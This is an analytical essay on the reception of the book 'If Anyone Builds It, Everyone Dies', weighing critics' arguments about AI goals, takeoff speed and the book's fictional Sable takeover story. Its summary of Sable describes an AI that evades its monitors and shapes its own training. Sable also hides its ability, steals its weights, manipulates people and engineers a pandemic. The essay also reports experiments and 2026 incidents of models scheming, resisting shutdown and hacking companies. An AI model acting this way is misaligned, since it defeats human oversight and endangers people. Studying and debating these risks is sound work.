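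Before the lottery, though, MIRI spends a long section explaining why training leaves so much to chance. Developers can score what a system does and adjust it, but they have no way to give it a particular goal or check that it has that goal. A system can pass an ethics test without having human values. Good behavior in a test, where the AI has no chance of taking power, is poor evidence of what it would do if it had one. Chapter 5 has only the word "Similarly" in place of this explanation.

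MIRI also states what training and natural selection have in common, which is the sort of relationship Bartha asks for. It admits that deep learning is much less random than evolution, but says that both find simple solutions that are just good enough and then build on them. A critic could dispute this by citing the supplement, where Yudkowsky and Soares write that natural selection favors simple solutions much more sharply than gradient descent does. Both statements can be true, but the two processes are then less alike than a reader of the essay would suppose.

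The essay also has analogies, mostly a sentence or two long. For example, a person who trains a tiger not to eat them hasn't made it care whether they live, and the training may fail if they forget to feed it. MIRI lists "overreliance on analogies" among the common mistakes about AI, because people compare AI to something familiar instead of thinking about it on its own terms.

The birds help counter one such comparison, the habit of picturing a clever machine as a clever person. *The Problem* has nothing as memorable for that purpose, but its plain statements are easier to check. In a LessWrong comment on it, a reader challenged the claim that AI vastly outstrips people at a skill as soon as it can do it at all, or very soon afterward, and gave chess and essay writing as counterexamples. The person who replied agreed that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic". The parable would be hard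 to correct in this way because it contains no statement about AI.

### Andrew Miller on wanting

Andrew Miller's November 2025 *Book Review* in Changing Lanes opens with a parable about a djinn in a brass vessel. An adventurer asks why the djinn would want anything, and the same question underlies Miller's main criticism of the book, that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must want things.

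Miller describes their case as a chain of five steps, all of which must hold. The AI must develop preferences, these must conflict with ours, it must act on them by trying to eliminate humanity, it must succeed, and people must be unable to learn from smaller failures first. If each step were 90 percent likely given the ones before it, all five would be about 59 percent likely to hold. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response above 90 percent, so on Miller's reading the steps would have to be about 98 percent likely on average.

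Miller considers the first link the weakest. The case for it in Chapter 3 takes about 2,500 words and relies on a comparison with a robotaxi. A taxi that has memorized the way from city hall to the airport is useless in another city, while one that builds a map and plans a route can work anywhere. As Miller reads them, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the flexible taxi must want to arrive. He objects that it finds a way around a closed road for the same reason that a chess program defends its queen, which is that its design produces that output from that input.

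The authors could accept most of this, since they use "want" for a kind of behavior and make no claim about feelings. *The Road to Wanting* describes this behavior increasing gradually from thermostats to beavers. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that each time a wasp went to check her burrow, he moved the cricket she had left outside. She dragged it back and checked again forty times, but a wasp from another colony caught on after two or three. A beaver whose twigs break can look for a different kind. Animals that predict and adjust succeed at more tasks, so natural selection keeps favoring the ability. The authors expect AI training to favor it too.

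That answers the complaint about chess programs, but not Miller's further point that a system might plan well and still not protect its goals. An earlier essay, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, claims that pursuing a distant target past real-world obstacles involves something that looks like wanting from the outside. A LessWrong commenter questioned whether it follows that the system wants anything in particular, since it might be very good at working out which action would produce the most X, and just as good at doing so for Y, without pursuing either. In *The Problem*, MIRI argues that an AI with a goal would treat shutdown or retraining as an obstacle to it. This is persuasive if the system already has a lasting goal, but Miller and the commenter doubt that premise.

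Miller reposted the review in 2026 with a note on newer evidence. By his account, Anthropic had models grade transcripts and told them that a negative judgment would get the transcript's author "punished". The models gave positive judgments about 74 percent of the time. When Anthropic told them that a positive judgment would bring the punishment, they gave positive judgments to the same transcripts only 3 percent of the time. Miller concludes that these models steer by the consequences they expect, which he calls "a gesture toward" a goal, and says he is changing his view. The result bears on whether AIs want things, but it offers less support for the idea that they want alien things, since the models seem to have been sparing someone a punishment.

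Miller was also surprised that the book never mentions the paperclip maximizer, the imaginary AI that turns the planet into paperclips because its owners told it to make as many as possible. *The Problem* suggests why. MIRI distinguishes stories about being careful what you wish for from stories about summoning a demon that won't do what you say, and it thinks developers are nowhere near being able to make a wish. The paperclip story is about a wish that comes true, so it fits that view less well than the Correct-Nest parable, in which nobody gets to make a wish.

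### Robin Hanson on proving too much

The economist Robin Hanson responded to the book on the day it came out with *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He thinks its reasoning would apply to any descendants who differ from us, including human ones. Culture and selection will change what people want. If we divide future people into a small "us" and a much larger "them", we can't predict what the larger group will want, only that it will be far more powerful. By the book's logic, the larger group will kill the smaller one, and we ought to prevent the larger group from ever existing.

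The parable is open to this charge, because there would still be "a lot of other ways to be" if the alien species were replaced with human beings a hundred thousand years from now. Some people told Hanson that AI will change faster, or that human desires are less pliable. He answered that culture can also change values quickly and makes people quite pliable.

One reply under the post seems to be from Yudkowsky, since Hanson's answer refers to "your book". It compares the problem to building an engine, where random changes to the blueprint will ruin the engine but changes by someone who understands engines might not. It adds that good things will survive if those who value them deliberately pass them on. Hanson asks why such informed changes should be more feasible for human descendants than for AIs.

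The supplement has a better answer in *Human Values Are Contingent*, which, unlike the parable, gives a reason to treat human descendants and AIs differently. People wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this sympathy arose because early humans learned to predict one another by using their own brains as a model. Human descendants would presumably inherit that kind of brain, while an AI starts without one and has to learn about people from the outside.

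Some of what follows on the same page supports Hanson's side, though. Yudkowsky and Soares think the fight against slavery owed a great deal to Christian universalism, and they aren't sure a society can stay universalist for long without a religion like that. They would be "saddened, not shocked" to learn that only 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders like us. If kindness depends so much on historical accident, future people could lose it too. They still think kindness is much more likely to arise in an alien society than in an AI.

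Hanson also doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, or that training reveals nothing about what a mind will want later. A commenter objected that the book claims only that the details of those wants are unpredictable, as with the human taste for ice cream. Hanson replied that if people can predict the broad features of an AI's values, they can build AIs with broad features they like.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI whose values are broadly right could still be disastrous. They imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the love of novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could get that close could probably also stop the AI and fix what was missing. Hanson thinks there may be a long period in which people can respond to what AIs do and reward the behavior they like. In that case people could correct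 a near miss, and the argument would need Yudkowsky and Soares's separate claim that humanity gets only one try.

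## The fictional extinction story in the middle chapters

In chapters 7 to 9, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable. The story illustrates how, if humanity gets only one try at superintelligence, that try could fail before anyone noticed.

### Galvanic and Sable

In the near future, an AI company named Galvanic finishes training a model called Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares give Sable three advantages over earlier models: it has a long-term memory like a person's, it performs better the more machines it runs on, and it reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI) for 16 hours to work on a batch of math problems. The batch includes the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved when the book came out.

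Training has made Sable inclined to seek knowledge and use resources efficiently, so it spends part of the night improving the way it thinks. Within an hour its thoughts have changed so much that Galvanic's monitors can no longer recognize a thought about escaping. Sable realizes it could get more of what it wants by escaping. It also knows that Galvanic will use gradient descent the next day to strengthen whatever thinking led to correct answers. So while it solves some of the problems, it keeps repeating the thoughts it wants its future copies to have. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis too, but holds back to avoid attention. The engineers are pleased with the results and run the update. A few days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers.

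In chapter 8 the copies at these companies begin to coordinate. Sable steals its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and gets 2,000 GPUs where a copy can run unmonitored. Then it tries to make itself smarter but finds it has its own alignment problem, because gradient descent would change what it wants and it doesn't yet understand itself well enough to make the improvements by hand. It settles for breaking into Galvanic and replacing the company's next public model, Sable-mini, with one it has designed. Over the following months it earns money, befriends lonely people, scams others, influences lobbyists and sabotages rival AI projects.

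Some military labs remain out of Sable's reach, and it still depends on human infrastructure, so it wants a way to weaken people while choosing whom to save. It designs a virus that causes cancer about a month after what feels like a cold. The virus gets out of a San Francisco institute, where a researcher says he was trying to make a cure. Sable-mini needs an hour of computing to design each patient's treatment, so humanity gives it every GPU in the world. A tenth of the population dies within six months, and robots take over the jobs of the dead. Then the cancers come back, and the narrator addresses the reader as a patient whose AI doctor has just found one.

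In chapter 9, three years after leaving the lab, Sable understands its own workings and can rewrite itself without losing its goals. It quickly becomes a superintelligence, develops molecular factories in about a week, and fills the Earth with fusion reactors, using the oceans as coolant until the water boils. Anyone it hasn't killed on purpose dies as a side effect. It turns the planet into computers and interstellar probes, and distant aliens who find their way blocked wish that Earth had never existed.

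### How it differs from the parables

The Sable story takes up about 40 pages, compared with six for the bird parable in chapter 5. The parables have no particular setting, and their narrator reminds the reader that he made them up, whereas the Sable story takes place among real technology. According to extracts in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the narrator compares Sable-mini to OpenAI's o3-mini and says that the trick of repeating thoughts is a more sophisticated version of something Anthropic's Claude tried in 2024.

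Other details are invented. Sable improves when it runs on more machines, following a "parallel scaling law" that Galvanic's scientists have discovered, and no current model works that way. A general reader can't easily tell the real details from the invented ones, so the real ones lend the invented ones some credibility. The narrator's arithmetic also lends them credibility, with the calculation that Sable thinks over a trillion thoughts that night and that a person would need 14,000 years to get through as many words.

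In other chapters, Yudkowsky and Soares follow a parable by explaining what it means for AI, as they do after the story of the birds. The extinction story is already about AI, and some of the explanation is built into the plot, where the arguments of Part I appear as events. The best example is Sable's failed attempt to improve itself. Sable runs into the alignment problem even though the goals at stake are its own, which illustrates the point that the problem isn't limited to careless companies.

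In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the authors explain that they made Galvanic, the company in the story, fairly careful "to provide a challenge to Sable". They also respond to readers who think a real company would take more care, arguing that Galvanic's lapses are realistic.

As in the parables, the reader knows more than the characters, because the narrator reports what Sable is thinking while the engineers see only solved problems. After a chapter and a half of watching other people miss the danger, the reader loses this advantage in the AI doctor passage, which puts the reader in the patients' position.

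### Telling what nobody can predict

Yudkowsky and Soares say in the introduction that how a superintelligence would win is a hard call, and in chapter 6 that it would probably use something nobody has thought of. They then tell a detailed story of how one wins, which includes neighbors who play the bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult and distract someone at the wrong moment.

In a coda after chapter 9, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that only the story's ending is a prediction, and they return to their chess comparison, now using the program Stockfish. In *Resources for Part II*, on the companion website, they write that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that a longer book would have explored several. They also concede that the whole path is very unlikely, even though each of their choices may seem plausible.

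This concession follows from the conjunction rule in probability. Two things can't both happen more often than either one does, so adding a detail to a forecast can only lower its probability or leave it the same. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that some AI will escape and defeat humanity. Suppose the reader also thinks the AI would steal its own weights in half of those cases, use an artificial disease in a fifth of that half, and replace the dead with robots in half of the cases that include both. The chance of the whole plot is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 1.5 percent.

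A detailed story can nonetheless feel more likely than its outline. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, apparently because the invasion supplied a reason for the break. Sable's virus may likewise make the forecast feel more likely to readers who wonder how an AI would kill everyone, even though specifying the virus makes the forecast less probable.

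"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" defends the story by arguing that many different plots would end in extinction. In the example, 28.5 of the 30 percentage points belong to plots that nobody has written down, so showing that Sable's exact plan couldn't work would barely change the total. The story illustrates this by giving Sable several methods at each step. Sable might get its weights out through corporate spies, a software flaw or a legitimate file transfer, and pay for its computers with stolen cryptocurrency, bank fraud or blackmail. Each alternative makes the step more likely, because only one has to succeed.

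This protects the thesis from criticism of the plot, but it also means the plot can't do much to support the thesis. The 30 percent has to come from somewhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Why did you pick this setup?*, writing that the arguments in Part I "are what ultimately carry the case". They say that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing than one, but that they didn't have the time or space.

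*Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (Johnson, 2026), written two months before Johnson's reading group met, gives the core argument as the blogger Scott Alexander summarized it. In Alexander's summary, nobody really knows how to give an AI specific goals, AI is getting smarter quickly, and people replaced chimps because they were smarter, so "maybe AI will eventually replace us". This version doesn't depend on a virus or stolen weights, and Alexander uses "maybe" twice in a few lines. It is duller than the Sable story and much more likely to be right. According to Collier, Alexander recommends the book to general readers even though he is much less certain of its main premise.

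On the same page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make the AI too easy to align or too weak. The exercise may well expose a skeptic's assumptions. But a detailed happy ending is also a long chain of guesses, so the conjunction rule makes it improbable too. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say nobody can predict the future in such detail, so a skeptic's failure to write a convincing story doesn't show that things will go badly.

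Yudkowsky and Soares also chose their plot partly to sound plausible. They set it in the near future because that is easier to write, and they call the result "more plausible, and thus less realistic" because they expect the real future to be full of strange details that would make bad fiction. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that the story could have moved faster. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself, taking the story from the start of chapter 7 to superintelligence in chapter 9, but they thought readers would find that harder to believe.

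Yudkowsky and Soares use xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, as their example of a true story that sounds false. The company released a pornographic anime companion and won a Defense Department contract while Grok was calling itself Adolf Hitler. They are right that readers wouldn't believe this in a novel. However, they wrote the Sable story to seem more believable than what they actually expect, so a reader who finds it believable is partly responding to how it was written. They say on the website that they did this, but most readers of the book won't see it there.

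### Third-rate sci-fi and mushroom clouds

In *The end is nigh*, a review in the British magazine The Spectator, James Ball (2025) calls the story "third-rate sci-fi" by a man who made his name partly with Harry Potter fan fiction. He remarks that Sable predictably targets AI researchers first. He also notes that in both the story and the parables, skeptics scoff at a wiser and more alarmed character shortly before dying horribly.

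Ball's more serious complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares never show why safeguards would inevitably fail, though he accepts that AI has advanced faster than expected and that nobody fully understands how current models work. In the story, a safeguard fails because monitors built to read one kind of thinking can't read another. That detail makes the failure easy to imagine, but one invented example doesn't show that failure is inevitable.

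Johnson enjoyed the story much more. He loved its "cataclysmic imagination" and guessed that the stories account for the book's popularity, but by the time the oceans boil, he felt he was reading science fiction. By comparison, he wrote, people created treaties, hotlines and satellite monitoring for nuclear weapons because they had seen Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the photographs still frighten people who weren't alive in 1945. He added that films have given us a picture of the malicious robot but not of an algorithm in a server farm. He wondered whether anyone could make a blockbuster out of Sable if the AI has no conscious intent.

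Johnson's comparison suggests that any story about extinction can frighten readers only so much. Hiroshima frightened people because it had happened, and a writer can't get the same effect by describing an invented disaster more vividly. Boiling oceans may even weaken the story, because they are so far from anything a reader has seen. The sentence about the AI doctor is closer to ordinary life and probably more effective.

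Johnson also had a simpler reason for doubt. He uses AI tools every day, and wrote in January 2026 that he had never seen one pursue an intent of its own and that Gemini had only ever done what he asked.

*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) focuses more on physical obstacles. Kaveh, a physicist and author of hard science fiction, writes mainly about a different scenario, *AI 2027*. He complains that such stories spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and two or three vague paragraphs on killing everyone. He thinks these stories present the physical world as a chessboard, where the smarter player always finds a way, when in reality somebody has to haul enormous amounts of material around the globe without being caught.

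This objection only partly applies to Chapter 8, where Sable spends months getting into laboratories, promoting robotics and working through human helpers, and keeps people alive because it still needs them. It applies more to Chapter 9, where about a week of experiments gets Sable past most of the bottlenecks Kaveh has in mind. Kaveh's point also applies to the coda's use of Stockfish. In chess, both players know the rules and moving a piece takes no resources, so a spectator can be sure of the winner from skill alone.

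### The video version

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on major world problems, retold the story in a 40-minute film on its YouTube channel, AI in Context. In a document about the changes to the story, AI in Context says it made them because the film also had to cover the book's arguments and because the makers wanted Sable to be more like current AI.

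| In the book | In the video |
|---|---|
| Sable reasons in vectors of 16,384 numbers | It reasons in tokens, the word fragments that current chatbots use |
| One mind thinks across 200,000 GPUs | Many separate copies run at once |
| Sable shapes the update that Galvanic will make the next day | It fine-tunes its own weights |
| Sable has a long-term memory like a person's | The makers left this out for simplicity |
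| There are many math problems and several waves of the pandemic | The makers simplified or cut these |

The video's makers say they aren't criticizing the book's realism and only want to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. Their version is still stronger by the conjunction rule, because it assumes only a scaled-up chatbot. The book's story needs a parallel scaling law, a new kind of reasoning and a new kind of memory, and it can fail if any one of these never arrives.

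80,000 Hours' reference page, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists evidence under the heading "How Realistic Is the Sable Story?" The evidence includes experiments in which models schemed, resisted shutdown or seemed to notice they were being tested, as well as material on biological risk and self-improvement. Most of this bears on the first half of the story, and no experiments support the molecular factories or boiling oceans.

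The video also includes people who disagree about the book, among them a sitting member of Congress, a former senior AI adviser to Donald Trump and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Its presenter, Aric, found the book by Yudkowsky and Soares compelling and finished it more worried than when he began. But what stayed with him was Soares's analogy about a plane.

### Reading Sable after the summer of 2026

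Johnson's remark that he had never seen an AI act on its own intent was reasonable in January 2026 but hard to repeat by August. According to *One Year Closer*, a post Yudkowsky and Soares wrote with Duncan Sabien for the book's anniversary on September 16, AI agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. In July they hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In a similar incident at Anthropic that month, the AI manipulated people. OpenAI disclosed some of this at the end of July, and in August the situation turned out to have been much worse than the first announcements implied.

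Several of these events closely resemble events in chapters 7 and 8. Copies of an AI coordinate without permission, look for computing resources and internet access, break into a company and manipulate people, while the developer understands only part of what is happening. The agents' aims came from their training, as Sable's do, since the agents were largely trying to cheat on their assigned tasks.

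That aim is also the most important difference. Sable has a lasting plan and hides it for three years. The OpenAI agents wanted to pass their tasks, and by Patel's account, which the authors quote with approval, their groups kept getting wiped out and starting again. Patel calls these groups "civilizations" that chose leaders and investigated their own mortality. This description makes the agents sound more like Sable than a plain list of their actions would. People also found out about the agents' actions within months. And everything happened on computers, so the summer's events did not test the plague, the robots or the week of molecular engineering, which are the parts Kaveh doubts.

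In the post's title, the authors present the year as movement toward the ending they predicted, the only part of the story they asked anyone to treat as a forecast. They also recall the book's reception, from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, but their account of the year is mostly about agents and hacking.

German readers had already heard this news when they encountered Sable. In June, MIRI had written in *Announcing* (2026) that it expected a German edition later that year. Vera Linß reviewed the book as a new release for the Catholic news agency KNA on September 28, in *Maschine gegen Mensch* ("Machine Against Human") (2026). She finds it oppressive how much reality there is in Sable, which develops its peculiarities in secret and then spreads through company networks. Ball had read the same story a year earlier and thought it was bad science fiction. Linß is cautious about the news, writing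 that agents have "supposedly" taken on a life of their own and that AI companies have business reasons for talking about danger. She concludes that the book offers important arguments for an international agreement, though she considers one hardly feasible at the moment.

In a November 2026 *Book Review* on his site The Earthbound Report, Jeremy Williams grants that AI models have proved capable of deceiving, cheating and escaping, but he still doesn't see why a superintelligence would want to consume everything. He writes that this might be the default setting of American capitalism, and asks why a machine would share it. Williams accepts the beginning of the story, which Johnson had doubted, but doubts the end. Comparing two different reviewers can't show that the incidents changed anybody's mind, but it does suggest which objections reviewers were still comfortable making by the end of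 the year.

The events of 2026 may fit one of the story's alternative openings better than the published one. *Why did you pick this setup?* sketches three alternatives in a few lines each. In the third, there is no sudden breakthrough. AIs work on their own for longer and longer, often pursuing ends that nobody quite intended, and people keep things going with patches and workarounds. This is mostly fine until an ordinary Tuesday, when the AIs have become able to cut humanity out if they try.

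## Plain language and the technical detail left out

Sable gets past Galvanic's engineers partly because it knows how their training procedure, gradient descent, will change it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain gradient descent in chapter 2 to readers who may not have done any mathematics since school. A fuller explanation shows what they left out to keep it simple.

### How training adjusts the weights

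A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The book presents the calculation as a recipe in the first person: multiply each input by one weight, add another weight, "replace it with zero if it's negative", and keep going. The recipe leaves out a lot, but it isn't false. In *“Obvious” Insights Take Time*, on the companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that multiplying, adding, and replacing negative numbers with zero are more or less the three critical operations in a real network.

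Training changes a network's weights until its answers are good. Suppose a network has one input, 2, and two weights, 0.5 and 1. Its answer is 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2, but the right answer is 5. The trainer needs a number that measures how wrong the answer is, which 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, calls the cost. A common choice is the square of the error, which here is 9.

Calculus then gives the rate at which the cost changes with each weight. Raising the first weight lowers the cost at a rate of 12, and raising the second lowers it at a rate of 6, because the input of 2 doubles the effect of the first. These rates make up the gradient. Gradient descent moves each weight by its rate times a small number called the step size. With a step size of 0.05, the weights become 1.1 and 1.3, the answer rises to 3.5 and the cost falls to 2.25. Each further step halves the remaining error.

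With a step size of 0.3, the weights jump to 4.1 and 2.8, and the answer overshoots to 11. The next step moves the weights to −3.1 and −0.8, giving −7, which the recipe replaces with zero. Small changes to the weights no longer change the answer, so the gradient is also zero and the network is stuck on a wrong answer.

A language model does the same thing on a far larger scale. *A Full Description of an LLM*, also on the companion website, describes Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with its weights. Given some text, Llama assigns each of 128,256 tokens (words or pieces of words) a probability of coming next. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. A method called backpropagation calculates how each weight affected the result by working backward through the network's 126 layers using the chain rule from calculus. *Gradient Descent*, a post on an Oregon State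 University blog, explains the method in plain words. Training then adjusts all 405 billion weights at once. The weights start out random, and Meta trained them on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 38 septillion computations (38 followed by 24 zeros).

### What the short version loses

The book's recipe for gradient descent omits how to choose the starting weights, how large a step to take, and the calculus used to find the step's direction. The supplement warns that a programmer who tried the method after reading chapter 2 would probably hit an error quickly, perhaps because a weight had grown too large for the computer to handle.

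The first two omitted details matter little to the argument, though including them might have helped it. Researchers proposed neural networks in 1943 but took about six decades to learn to shrink the random starting weights by a suitable constant. For a long time they also used a formula called the sigmoid where the book's recipe replaces negative numbers with zero. The sigmoid's slope is never more than a quarter, so unless the weights make up for it, ten layers of sigmoids shrink the gradient by a factor of at least a million, and learning almost stops. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that even simple solutions can take decades to find, which is part of their case that nobody should count on solving alignment in time. In the supplement they also quote the researchers who introduced one of the formulas Llama uses, who couldn't explain why it worked and credited "divine benevolence".

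Leaving out the calculus matters more. In the small example, a single wrong answer was enough to show that the first weight should move twice as far as the second. But in chapter 4, Yudkowsky and Soares write that training "stumbles across bits and pieces of mental machinery" inside the AI, which makes training sound like natural selection, which keeps whichever random variations work. They acknowledge in the supplement that training adjusts every weight directly, but someone who reads only the book may think training is more like evolution than it is.

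This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because the cost function measures only what the model does. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that training isn't "a friendly genie" and tends to settle on whatever mechanism most easily produces better-scoring behavior, even if that gives the model drives nobody intended. But the developers choose what to score, and a reader who knew that would be better placed to ask how well they can make that choice.

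### Details and premises

A book this short has to omit most of what its authors know. Some of the omitted details, such as the size of the starting weights, could turn out either way without affecting the conclusion. Other omissions concern premises the conclusion needs. The missing calculus, for example, bears on the premise that training resembles natural selection closely enough to produce similar surprises. A reader who doubts that premise has no reason to accept what follows from it.

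Transformer's *Book Review* faults Yudkowsky and Soares for mentioning chains of thought and distillation without explaining them adequately. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. Both are minor details in the book's argument, but the inadequate explanation of chains of thought weakens the Sable story. Sable reasons in numbers, and a reader who doesn't know that many models reason in readable words can't tell what Galvanic gave up by allowing this.

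The reviewer also thinks five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl are misplaced. They do at least support a premise, since chapter 10 uses reactors, space probes and computer security to show how hard it is to get a dangerous technology right without practice. One participant in the discussion under Max Harms's *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) thought that a gradual approach to controlling AI would probably work if it took all three examples seriously, but complained that people mostly cite gradual progress as a reason not to face such problems. That is a fair reason to include the subject, though perhaps not to spend five pages on it.

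Transformer's reviewer raises a more serious problem, asking why an AI with strange goals would necessarily exterminate us when people keep monkeys around. Yudkowsky and Soares do argue for the premise that it would. Collier lists five objections that they answer in chapter 5, including that people might be useful to an AI or make good pets. A commenter under the Transformer review replied that the side effects of human activity endanger more than half of primate species, and that people have valued lumber and farmland more than the monkeys living there. The book could have included this answer, which took only a few sentences.

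The reviewer also wanted much more of the recent experimental evidence that the authors' worries are coming true. *jdp reviews iabied* is more generous. It finds the book less abstract than the authors' earlier work and notes its examples of odd AI behavior, such as glitch tokens (unusual strings that make a model behave strangely). This reviewer's main regret is that the book leaves out a study by the research group METR on how long a task AI agents can complete, though the review allows for the lag in publishing. That study bears mainly on when powerful AI will arrive, which the authors decline to predict, so it matters little to their thesis. Experiments in which models deceive people or resist retraining are more important, since they support premises that many readers doubt.

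Some of what the book and its critics said about AI's limits in 2025 is now out of date. Yudkowsky and Soares called OpenAI's o1 "shallow" in some important sense compared with a twelve-year-old, and wrote that human researchers made the big breakthroughs, though they added "yet". Collier wrote that current AIs struggled to form goals and carry out long-term plans. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, a change that Yudkowsky and Soares had allowed for with "yet".

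### The reader who wanted a foundation text

*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. The reviewer had expected Yudkowsky to describe in great detail how modern AI works, why more advanced versions would be dangerous, and why current safety work is likely to fail, but found only a brief description of the technology and "a completely abstract argument". The reviewer thought readers would learn that AIs have trillions of parameters, that they are black boxes, and that companies grow them, but would have little to say if pressed on how the growing leads to bad goals.

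The reviewer was hoping for a different kind of book, and much of what they found missing is technical detail. But some of their unanswered questions are about the book's premises. Developers already use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the kind they rate highly. The reviewer thinks this has made current AIs fairly well aligned and asks why it would stop working. They also ask whether people wouldn't notice a badly misaligned AI before it could kill everyone.

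Yudkowsky and Soares answer the first question in chapter 4. In a passage the reviewer quotes, they say an AI trained to get cheerful responses from users would acquire machinery that points toward cheerfulness without caring about cheerfulness itself. A smarter version would find or invent interactions it liked better. The reviewer says they support this with only a few vague examples, and that it seems more natural for a system to prefer what it was trained to do.

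In the supplement, the authors give a real example: developers often rewarded models for flattering users, which is likely part of why some became sycophantic enough to induce psychosis. Collier had similarly said that chatbots flatter people for the very comprehensible reason that it increases engagement. In the discussion under Harms's essay, a commenter who works at MIRI answered her by urging caution about such explanations, citing a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues that tested whether sycophancy comes from training on human ratings. When the researchers selected more strongly for answers that a model of those ratings scored highly, only one of three kinds of sycophancy increased. Two of the three increased during reinforcement learning, but the models were already quite sycophantic at the start. The authors' hedged claim is better supported than Collier's confident one, but it also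 simplifies these mixed results.

The Effective Altruism Forum reviewer argued that people won't join a campaign about something they don't feel they understand, and that most people know enough about nuclear power to explain how it could go wrong. A French commenter on the reviewer's LessWrong post replied that people only think they know enough, and questioned whether a protest movement needs technical understanding at all. In a Belgian poll, 13 percent thought the vapor from cooling towers was radioactive gas, 9 percent thought it was carbon dioxide, and 20 percent didn't know. The commenter suggested that public ignorance might help a campaign against AI by letting it tell different groups different things, but admitted that this was terrible.

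The polls suggest that a movement can grow without much technical knowledge, but they are an awkward precedent for MIRI, which wants people to act because they understand the danger. The movement against nuclear power also shows how hard it can be to correct people's mistakes once they have taken a side.

### Whether the argument needs a fast takeoff

In her review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier concentrates on fast takeoff, a rapid jump in AI ability from below human level to far above it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the idea two sentences in the introduction, but she thinks their conclusion depends on it. In chapters 10 and 11, they say that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. In her view, they are assuming that superintelligence will be so unlike earlier AIs that studying those AIs can't teach us anything. She thinks developers will get more than one try if progress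 is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

She also thinks progress has been fairly predictable so far. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but by September 2025 it had been in that range for years. In mathematics, at least, it now seems to be leaving the range, about four years after the release of ChatGPT. That is far slower than an overnight jump, but it still gives governments little time to negotiate a treaty.

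Collier reports that Yudkowsky, in reply to an earlier version of her review, said he doesn't believe his arguments depend on fast takeoff. She disagrees, because she finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain, or that every attempt to prevent it must fail, without some radical discontinuity.

Harms, who works at MIRI, took Yudkowsky's side. He points out that Sable doesn't improve itself much until it has already defeated humanity, and says Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way to show that they didn't need an intelligence explosion. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid spotted too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. Knowledge of spacecraft still helps, but a miss would kill everyone. Similarly, a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails might teach people something, but it gives them no experience with one strong enough to succeed.

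In her answer, Collier withdrew her most extreme wording. She had said the book needs an intelligence explosion, in which AIs build better AIs in an accelerating loop, but now said it needs only "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems. She still saw one in the story, where Sable overnight becomes able to escape. Another participant objected that earlier models in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining, and that Galvanic's engineers had given Sable its way of reasoning in numbers. Collier accepted the correction about the engineers but noted that the safeguard fails when Sable then develops new concepts that its monitors can't read.

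Collier also found a gap in Harms's argument. He had defined the "it" in the title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. By that definition it could take over, but she doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could. An AI might outperform every human expert and still be unable to engineer a virus without long laboratory experiments. She thinks AI could stay at that level for some time, and that what happens during that time will depend on how people and other AIs respond.

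Another participant in the thread under *Contra Collier on IABIED* doubted that there would be an "it" at all. If people improved their descendants by genetic engineering, the descendants would eventually surpass us in everything and gradually hold more of the important jobs and wealth, but no laboratory would ever build "the superhuman". The participant expects AIs to gain control in the same way, with people correcting mistakes as they go. Someone replied that the point of no return could come long before an AI seized anything. Five years earlier, the stock market had not depended much on AI, but by 2025 people in the same discussion were warning that a ban could cause a crash. The person wondered how much harder stopping would be in another five years.

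How much people can learn from weaker AIs seems to matter at least as much as takeoff speed. Suppose current methods would fail on a superintelligence 90 percent of the time, but developers can study five weaker generations first. If each generation halves the risk, it falls to about 3 percent. If each removes only a tenth of the remaining risk, it falls to 53 percent, and if none of the lessons carry over, it stays at 90 percent. A fast takeoff would leave fewer generations to learn from, but a slow one helps only if the lessons still apply to the superintelligence. Harms similarly writes that alignment work done on Monday has to be relevant on Tuesday.

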